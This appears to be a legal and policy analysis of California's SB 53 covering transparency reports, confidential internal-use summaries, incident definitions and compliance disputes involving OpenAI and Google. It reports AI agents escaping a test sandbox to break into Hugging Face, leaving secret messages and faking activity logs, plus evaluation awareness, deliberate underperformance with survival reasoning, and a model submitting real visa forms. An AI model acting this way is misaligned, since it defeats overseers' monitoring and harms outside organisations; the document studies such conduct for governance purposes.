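Reports could also become less detailed as models become more dangerous. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but readers would learn less about how far the model exceeds the threshold. SB 53 wouldn't prevent this, because it requires only summaries of the assessments that a company's own framework calls for.

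### Missing, thin and amended reports

The clearest complaint about a missing report in 2026 concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but critics pointed out that it didn't cover the Pro version. OpenAI isn't known to have answered them publicly. (The better-known dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether OpenAI followed its framework.)

Whether the omission broke the law depends on how GPT-5.4 Pro differs from the ordinary version. If OpenAI trained it further, it may be a substantially modified version that needed its own report. If it is the same model with more computation spent on each answer, OpenAI can argue that it didn't modify the model. Extra computation can still make answers noticeably better, including answers to dangerous questions, so a test of the ordinary version may understate the risk. This is a gap in the law, because the definition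 of a frontier model counts only the computation used in training.

Complaints about thin reports are more common, and they usually concern information that the law doesn't require. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed when it recognized a test, or whether the change was for the better. Anthropic had checked records of its behavioral tests for signs inside the model that it had recognized a test and let this affect a choice. It found them in 43% of the records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

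That could matter a lot. Suppose Anthropic had 100 records, the model behaved badly in 3 of them, and all 3 were among the 57 in which it showed no such awareness:

3 / 100 = 3%, but 3 / 57 = 5.3%

If the model behaved well in the other 43 only because it had recognized a test, the second figure would be a better guide to its behavior in real use. These numbers are invented, and the effect could also run in the other direction. As cheema acknowledges, Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure this awareness and admits being less confident in the results because of it. Anthropic isn't known to have replied to the criticism. It very likely complied with the law anyway, because the law requires it to summarize its results, not to run the most informative analysis.

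Mowshowitz also objects to the card more broadly, because he thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed the answer. He disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. In its September card, Anthropic used a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress, caused by AI, as one sign that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Days before Mowshowitz wrote, the outside evaluator METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research and development at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly up to threefold. Because that estimate is so close to a doubling, readers would benefit greatly from knowing how Anthropic measures the pace, but the law doesn't require the company to explain this.

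Companies also add information after launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and made substantive changes on 9 September. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and added a warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That warning would have helped the people who got access in the first few days.

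SB 53 has no rule on correcting transparency reports. A company that leaves out a required result at launch has missed the deadline, even if it adds the result later. Clarifying a result that was in the report from the start doesn't count as missing the deadline, and punishing it would discourage companies from fixing mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic list such edits in change logs, although the law doesn't require them to. The law also doesn't require a company to update a report if it later learns that a model is riskier than it thought.

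### What can a company black out?

A company may redact a transparency report or framework when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Alder could black out the names of the viruses in its tests, since they might help an attacker, but it couldn't black out a bad result just to avoid putting off customers.

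The published version of a redacted report must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Alder might write, "We have removed the names of four viruses to protect public safety." The company must keep the unredacted information for five years but doesn't have to send the state a copy, so it initially decides for itself whether a redaction is necessary. The Attorney General could ask for the original in an investigation, but someone would have to suspect a problem first.

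The redaction rules apply only to text that a company removes from a document. Large developers only have to publish summaries, so they can usually leave out a sensitive detail without redacting anything or explaining its absence. They should rarely need to redact trade secrets, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose a model's design, training data or training compute.

Anthropic's September card shows how this can limit what readers learn. Anthropic thinks the model hasn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research, partly because of internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses these measures, but the company removed many of them from the public version as sensitive. Anthropic publishes that report under its voluntary policy, so SB 53's rules on redaction probably don't apply. The report has a section on the scope of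 its redactions, but SB 53 apparently doesn't require Anthropic to justify them or keep the full text.

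## What must companies tell the state in confidence?

A company has to publish a transparency report only when it gives outsiders access to a model, so the public may learn nothing about the models a company keeps to itself. For these models, SB 53 relies on confidential reports to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. In the first big test, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and Cal OES said OpenAI didn't have to report it.

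### Summaries of internal use

According to the text on AGORA, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells Cal OES in writing. Cal OES doesn't have to approve the schedule, and the law doesn't define "reasonable". On the default schedule, the state might not hear until the end of March about an assessment made in early January. A yearly schedule would be hard to defend, because OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

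Companies send the summaries through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyber threats. The public can use the same portal to report critical safety incidents.

Cal OES must protect the summaries from unauthorized access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents.

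The law gives Cal OES little to do with the summaries. It must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't give them the same permission for the summaries. Cal OES has some relevant expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi, now works there. Staff presumably read the summaries, but it's unclear what they could do about an alarming one.

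The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. Staff usually get access to a company's newest model first, and sometimes only they do, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1. They may also use it with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and let it work on the company's own code and computers. The committee quoted the California working group's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around oversight. Customers would have no chance to notice this in a model that only staff use.

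There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model got around a company's monitoring could help an attacker, and a company may write more candidly if competitors can't read the result. But secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing companies, and allowing that comparison was one of the main arguments for a disclosure law. Anthropic voluntarily publishes redacted Risk Reports that cover some internal models, so companies could probably make at least part of this information public.

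### What if a company assesses nothing?

The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't assessed the risks of internal use apparently has nothing to summarize. It doesn't have to report that it made no assessment. If Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, sends nothing for three months, Cal OES can't tell whether Alder made no assessment or made one and withheld it.

Whether Alder can skip the assessment depends on what it has promised about internal use in its framework, which it must follow. Suppose it promises an assessment before more than 200 employees use a new model:

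- If 500 employees are going to use the model and Alder assesses it first, Alder owes Cal OES a summary.
- If 500 employees use it and Alder never assesses it, Alder has broken its framework, but it arguably hasn't broken the duty to send summaries.
- If only 150 employees use it, Alder owes neither an assessment nor a summary, even if those 150 are its whole research team and the model can change the code that monitors it.

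The Attorney General could argue that a quarterly deadline makes sense only if companies assess internal use regularly. The Legislature probably expected them to, but a deadline is weak grounds for inferring a duty to assess, especially when companies can change it. The gap matters because OpenAI promises in its framework to apply its process to internal use only "in some cases".

In another respect the wording is broader than the rule for transparency reports, because it isn't limited to assessments made under a company's framework. If Alder's researchers ran an alarming experiment on their own initiative, Alder would have to summarize it for Cal OES, provided the experiment was an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

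The law doesn't define "internal use" either. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that testing an unfinished model is development rather than use, and that the summaries needn't cover it. The better reading is that running a model for any purpose, including a test, counts as use. Otherwise the summaries could leave out models at the stage when companies know least about them.

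A summary can also be very short. Alder might write that its model disabled its own monitoring in 3 of 200 trials and that Alder had therefore removed the model's access to the monitoring code. Or Alder might write only that it had assessed internal use and found the risk acceptable. Cal OES would learn almost nothing from the second summary, but that summary would probably comply with SB 53 unless it was misleading.

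Neither Cal OES nor any company is known to have disclosed how many summaries the state has received, who sent them or what they contained. The Public Records Act exemption covers the reports themselves but doesn't obviously cover a list of which companies have sent one and when, so a journalist could reasonably request that list.

### What is a critical safety incident?

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The names in the table are informal.

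| Kind | What has to happen | Harm required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | Some harm; the law doesn't specify how much |
| Loss of control | People lose control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

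Under these definitions, a company may have to report a minor injury but not a large financial loss. If a company lost control of a model and one person broke a wrist as a result, the company would have to report it. If the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, it wouldn't count as a loss-of-control incident. It probably wouldn't count as catastrophic harm either, because the damage is below $1 billion.

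A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and state whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report if it learns more. The law encourages, but does not require, companies to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold.

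If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a company detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody had released the weapon yet, it's hard to see which of the four kinds this would be, so the law may not require the company to tell the police.

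### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

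OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Dubach (2026), they reached five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it shipped. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July.

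In late August, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the AI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The investigators looked only at 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

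Assuming at least one of the models was above the compute threshold, did OpenAI have to report the breach to Cal OES?

The episode wasn't a compromised-weights incident, because there is no report that the agents took a frontier model's weights. Even if they had, it wouldn't have qualified, because nobody is known to have been hurt. For the same reason, it wasn't a loss-of-control incident, although OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models.

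Whether the breach was catastrophic harm depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to "materialize". The breach fits the list of dangerous conduct in two ways, since the models carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But on the narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property is lost. As far as anyone knows, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

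Under a broader reading, the smaller harm to Hugging Face might be enough if the attack could foreseeably have caused $1 billion in damage. Similarly, the risk of a forest fire arguably materializes when the fire starts, even if firefighters put it out after it has burned down one house. An attacker who tampered with widely used files on the site could conceivably do $1 billion in damage. Courts must interpret the law liberally, which helps this argument a little. But the narrow reading is more natural, because the law defines the risk as one of harm on that scale.

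Deception is the closest fit, but summaries of the law often omit it. The background paper for the Assembly's August hearing on the breach, Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only kind of incident that requires no harm.

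Faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring, although much depends on whose monitoring the agents were trying to evade. Escaping from a test environment also subverts the developer's controls, but an agent can do so without deceiving anyone.

The breach also has to fall outside the law's exclusion for tests, which applies only to deception incidents, and only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking with the safeguards off encourages models to get around whatever controls they find, but this seems like a stretch when the controls were there to contain the test.

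The hardest question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say the models were only trying to get the answers to a test, and that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques. But hundreds of agents attacked a real company over several days, faster than any human could have, and hid some of their activity. A developer that had thought its models wouldn't do this should now think a catastrophe is more likely. Whether the increase is "material" is a judgment call, but there is a serious argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach.

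If the duty applied, OpenAI would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the report would be due by 5 August at the latest. But if the faked logs were what made the breach reportable, and OpenAI learned about them only later, it could argue that the 15 days started then.

OpenAI might also owe Cal OES an internal-use summary. If it assessed whether the breach changed the catastrophic risk from its internal models, it had to send a summary of that assessment, even if the breach wasn't a critical safety incident. It isn't publicly known whether it did.

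### The August hearing

At a joint Assembly committee hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Cal OES isn't known to have published its reasoning on each part of the definition. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs after Snow spoke, so Cal OES may not have known about the strongest evidence for a deception incident. Its view doesn't settle whether the breach had to be reported, since the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces the law. He has announced an investigation of the breach.

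Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

If no incident has met the definition, a company that has reported nothing may be complying fully, so Bauer-Kahan's remark isn't evidence that companies are breaking the law. But her committee handled the bill, and if she can't tell whether companies are complying, ordinary Californians have little chance of knowing. Much of the problem comes from the confidentiality rules. Cal OES could help a lot by publishing a list of the companies that have sent internal-use summaries, without revealing what is in them.

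### Should companies have to report more?

After the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two more involving OpenAI, one at RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The State Department processed none of them. The visa case almost certainly falls outside the law's definition, since nobody was hurt and the model apparently submitted the real form only because the practice one had failed to load.

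A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists difficulties the working group had expected, including how to define a reportable event and whether the government would have enough staff to monitor the reports.

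The staffing problem could be severe if the definition were very broad. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a week and take some unauthorized step in one task out of 10,000:

1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 incidents a week

Five such companies would send Cal OES about 26,000 reports a year, nearly all of them trivial. A company that had to report every bad result might also test less thoroughly, which is a good reason to exclude tests designed to make a model misbehave from the reporting requirement.

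Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, and that he had worked with the governor to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He also told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The need for Newsom's signature plausibly explains why the definition is narrow, but it doesn't show that a narrow definition is better.

The main argument against the narrow definition is that it defeats the purpose of reporting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted potential harms to be "identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes", which is difficult when companies mostly have to report only after someone has been hurt. Catastrophes are also rare, so a system that records little else will have almost no data to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)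 counts near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) as incidents. It notes that reports can help prevent repeats, reveal new risks, test whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risks. Near misses are useful for all of these and much more common than disasters.

The public has therefore depended on companies' willingness to disclose incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents attacked. When KQED wrote about the breach, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents or may have kept quiet about them, and SB 53 gives the state no reliable way to find out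 which.

The critics seem to have the better argument. The risk of a flood of reports is a good reason not to require one for every misstep, but a weak reason not to require one when a model intrudes into another organization's systems. The governor's office has counted dozens of recent incidents of roughly that kind, and Cal OES could surely read dozens of reports a year. Even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The recommendations the governor released in November would also expand incident reporting.

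For now, the effect of the narrow definition will probably be clearest in Cal OES's yearly reports to the Legislature and the Governor, which begin on 1 January 2027. These must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed, without trade secrets or details that would endanger security. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, didn't meet the threshold, so its first report could omit it.

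## What counts as breaking a framework or misleading the public?

A large developer can break SB 53 by failing to follow its framework or by making a false or misleading statement about risk. The law excuses some honest mistakes in a company's statements, but not an honest misreading of its framework. That difference matters in the best-known dispute under the law so far, over whether OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026 without safeguards that its own rules required.

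### False and misleading statements

Under section 22757.12(e), no frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages those risks. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with," its framework.

Both bans apply outside official documents, so an interview or a social media post can break the law. The subject matter is narrower. A company could falsely claim that its chatbot never gives bad medical advice without breaking either ban, because bad advice isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. (Other laws might still apply.)

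The law doesn't define "materially". In consumer-fraud cases, California courts generally call a false statement material if a reasonable person would think it important when deciding what to do. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, announces that its filters blocked 96% of dangerous requests. If the true figure was 95.8%, the error isn't material, because nobody would have acted differently. If it was 93%, the error is material, because Alder's framework bars it from releasing the model if the filters block less than 95%.

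A true statement can also mislead. Alder might announce that its filters stopped 99% of test requests and leave out that they stopped only 60% of the requests from skilled attackers. Saying nothing at all is much harder to punish, because the bans cover only statements.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The company needs both. Imagine that Alder's chief executive tells a reporter that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and that this is false:

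- If she had already seen the trial in which the model helped novices, she didn't speak in good faith.
- If she believed it but had never asked her researchers, she spoke in good faith but probably not reasonably.
- If careful tests had found no danger and someone discovered a flaw in them months later, the exception protects Alder.

Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so Alder would probably have to show what its chief executive knew and why she believed it.

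A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That seems partly right. The exception ultimately protects an honest executive, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer that she say nothing. Smaller developers can mostly stay silent, while large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

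The good-faith exception covers only the bans on statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception. If Alder sincerely misunderstood its own rule and released a model that the rule prohibited, it would still have broken the law.

### What did OpenAI promise?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog that Gallagher writes for, soon alleged that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was presumably its SB 53 framework at the time. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

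The Midas Project's argument starts from OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

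OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more careful. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards".

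OpenAI doesn't appear to have argued that a precautionary rating triggers fewer duties than a confirmed one. That argument would be awkward, because there is little point in treating a model as dangerous and then skipping some of the precautions.

The dispute is mainly about which safeguards the rating triggered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them out in a table, and the position of the words in that table turns out to matter a lot. This is the entry for High cybersecurity capability, with most of it paraphrased:

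| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk | Criminals could automate and multiply attacks. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring could also stop the company from tracking every other risk |
| Safeguards | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; equally strong safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" |

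Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Safeguards against it stop the model from, for example, sabotaging its developer's research on its own initiative, whereas misuse safeguards stop criminals from hacking with the model. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the High rating "requires additional safeguards", but its examples, such as refusing to help steal credentials, all concern misuse.

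According to the Midas Project, a High rating and large-scale internal use are enough to require the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had already interpreted the requirement differently in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

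### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards exist to address risks, and the only misalignment risk in this entry depends on autonomy. A model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long is unlikely to take over its developer's monitoring system. OpenAI also labels the last column "guidelines", although elsewhere in the framework it says models at the High level "are required to have" effective safeguards.

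But the safeguards column has no autonomy condition, and two other parts of the framework make it hard to infer one. In a separate table, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. That rule already covers autonomous models that are High in cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity entry would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

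Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, is even more of a problem for OpenAI. It lists claims a company could establish to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by proving that a model lacked autonomy. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, there would be no reason to offer this option.

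At least one outside reader had understood the line this way long before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it qualifies this with "probably". After the release, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that the unconditional rule was also the better policy.

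The Midas Project has the better reading of the framework, mostly because of Appendix C.2, but the text isn't so clear that a judge would have to agree. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publishing a clarified framework, with a justification, before the release. Instead it put a note in the system card on release day and promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, by 7 March, if the note counted as a change to the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

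### Could the model act on its own?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this.

A proxy evaluation measures something related to an ability that has no good direct test. OpenAI admits in the system card that it lacks "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy, and names TerminalBench, a test of work in a computer's command line, as one proxy. According to Mowshowitz, the new model scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI didn't say in the card what score would have worried it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 77.3% is reassuring.

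The evidence is mixed. OpenAI wrote in the card that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of security analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex failed the two simulated attacks that most depended on evading defenses or hijacking network infrastructure, and it solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage scenarios run by the security company Irregular. Secretly sabotaging a company that is watching is also much harder than working on code for eight hours.

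Mowshowitz makes a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on settling the question. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, because it had no robust test for it, yet it treated the model as lacking autonomy. OpenAI could answer that its proxies and experts gave it reason to think the model lacked autonomy, whereas the model had passed all of OpenAI's cyber thresholds. That's a real difference, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had set a threshold for autonomy beforehand.

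The two readings of the framework therefore differ mainly in what they require when the evidence is poor. The Midas Project reads it as having required OpenAI either to show that the model lacked autonomy or to put other safeguards in place, while OpenAI reads it as having required neither unless the company found that the model was autonomous.

### Were the safeguards missing?

OpenAI had some protection against misalignment, because it had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months. It thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded in the system card that such monitoring didn't prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". OpenAI thus came close to admitting that, if the framework required these safeguards,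 the monitoring didn't meet the standard.

OpenAI could still try to rely on proof that the model has good values or reliably follows instructions, which Appendix C.2 also accepts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehavior. But it also found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research when told to, and that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, in some cases reasoning about "optimizing for survival". This evidence is mixed at best, and OpenAI didn't use it to argue that the model was safe for large-scale internal use.

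It would also matter in court that OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale internal deployment", although its monitoring of "all internal Codex usage" suggests that many employees used these models. SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models, so if OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with less than 10^26 operations, it could also deny that the duty to comply applied. OpenAI's records could settle how much compute it used, though public estimates can't.

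The claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework is fairly strong, and much stronger than the claim that it misled the public. Someone who read only the card's introduction might think that OpenAI had activated every safeguard the rating required, but OpenAI explained the gap later in the same document. Its statement that it was confident of complying could be wrong and still qualify as reasonable and in good faith. When Nolan asked about the case, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

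### Had a model become "critical"?

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought at least one of the models had reached the Critical level. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

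A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds and builds working "zero-day" exploits, which use previously unknown flaws, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out a new strategy for a complete cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The breach doesn't prove that a model met the first definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met it on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" was ambiguous. It might, for instance, require exploits that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Breaking out of one test environment and into one company is also weak evidence about "many" critical systems.

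The second definition fits better. The models worked over a weekend, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they apparently chose both the target and the method. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. But in February, OpenAI treated being unable to rule out a level as enough to apply it. By that standard, there was a good case for treating the unreleased model as Critical.

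OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it agreed, but promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had taken no part in the breach. It said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Sol was one of the two models in the breach, but OpenAI didn't name the other, more capable one.

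OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, but it did not halt all work on the model. It also extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing a new Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify before continuing. The framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI, and the company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level.

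SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to halt development. Since 28 May, OpenAI's legal framework has been the separate Frontier Governance Framework. Its third tier for cyber offense copies the voluntary policy's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits its promise to halt development. OpenAI may continue developing a model under the new framework if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

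The ban on misleading statements might still apply. If OpenAI kept telling the public that it would halt development at the Critical level without intending to, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a company that means its promise and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied, so the Attorney General would need evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended.

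The breach also weakened OpenAI's position on autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model behind it "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. In a post on 20 July, OpenAI said that another internal model, which could work alone for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't caught. It said it had paused access to that model and built new tests. These events suggest that OpenAI's earlier tests were a poor basis for ruling out autonomy, though they don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, since these were different models.

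### Allegations against other companies

Gallagher describes a similar dispute about Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The update appears to meet both conditions.

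When the Midas Project asked about the evaluations, a Google spokesperson said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

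If Google did the extra evaluations before the launch, it may well have followed its promise to evaluate. Gallagher's evidence casts more doubt on the spokesperson's first answer. If Deep Think ran on a new frontier model, Google may have had to publish a transparency report a week earlier, and the answer may have been materially misleading. But the timing of two launches is only circumstantial evidence, and the spokesperson might have made an honest mistake. Google's internal records would show which model Deep Think ran on.

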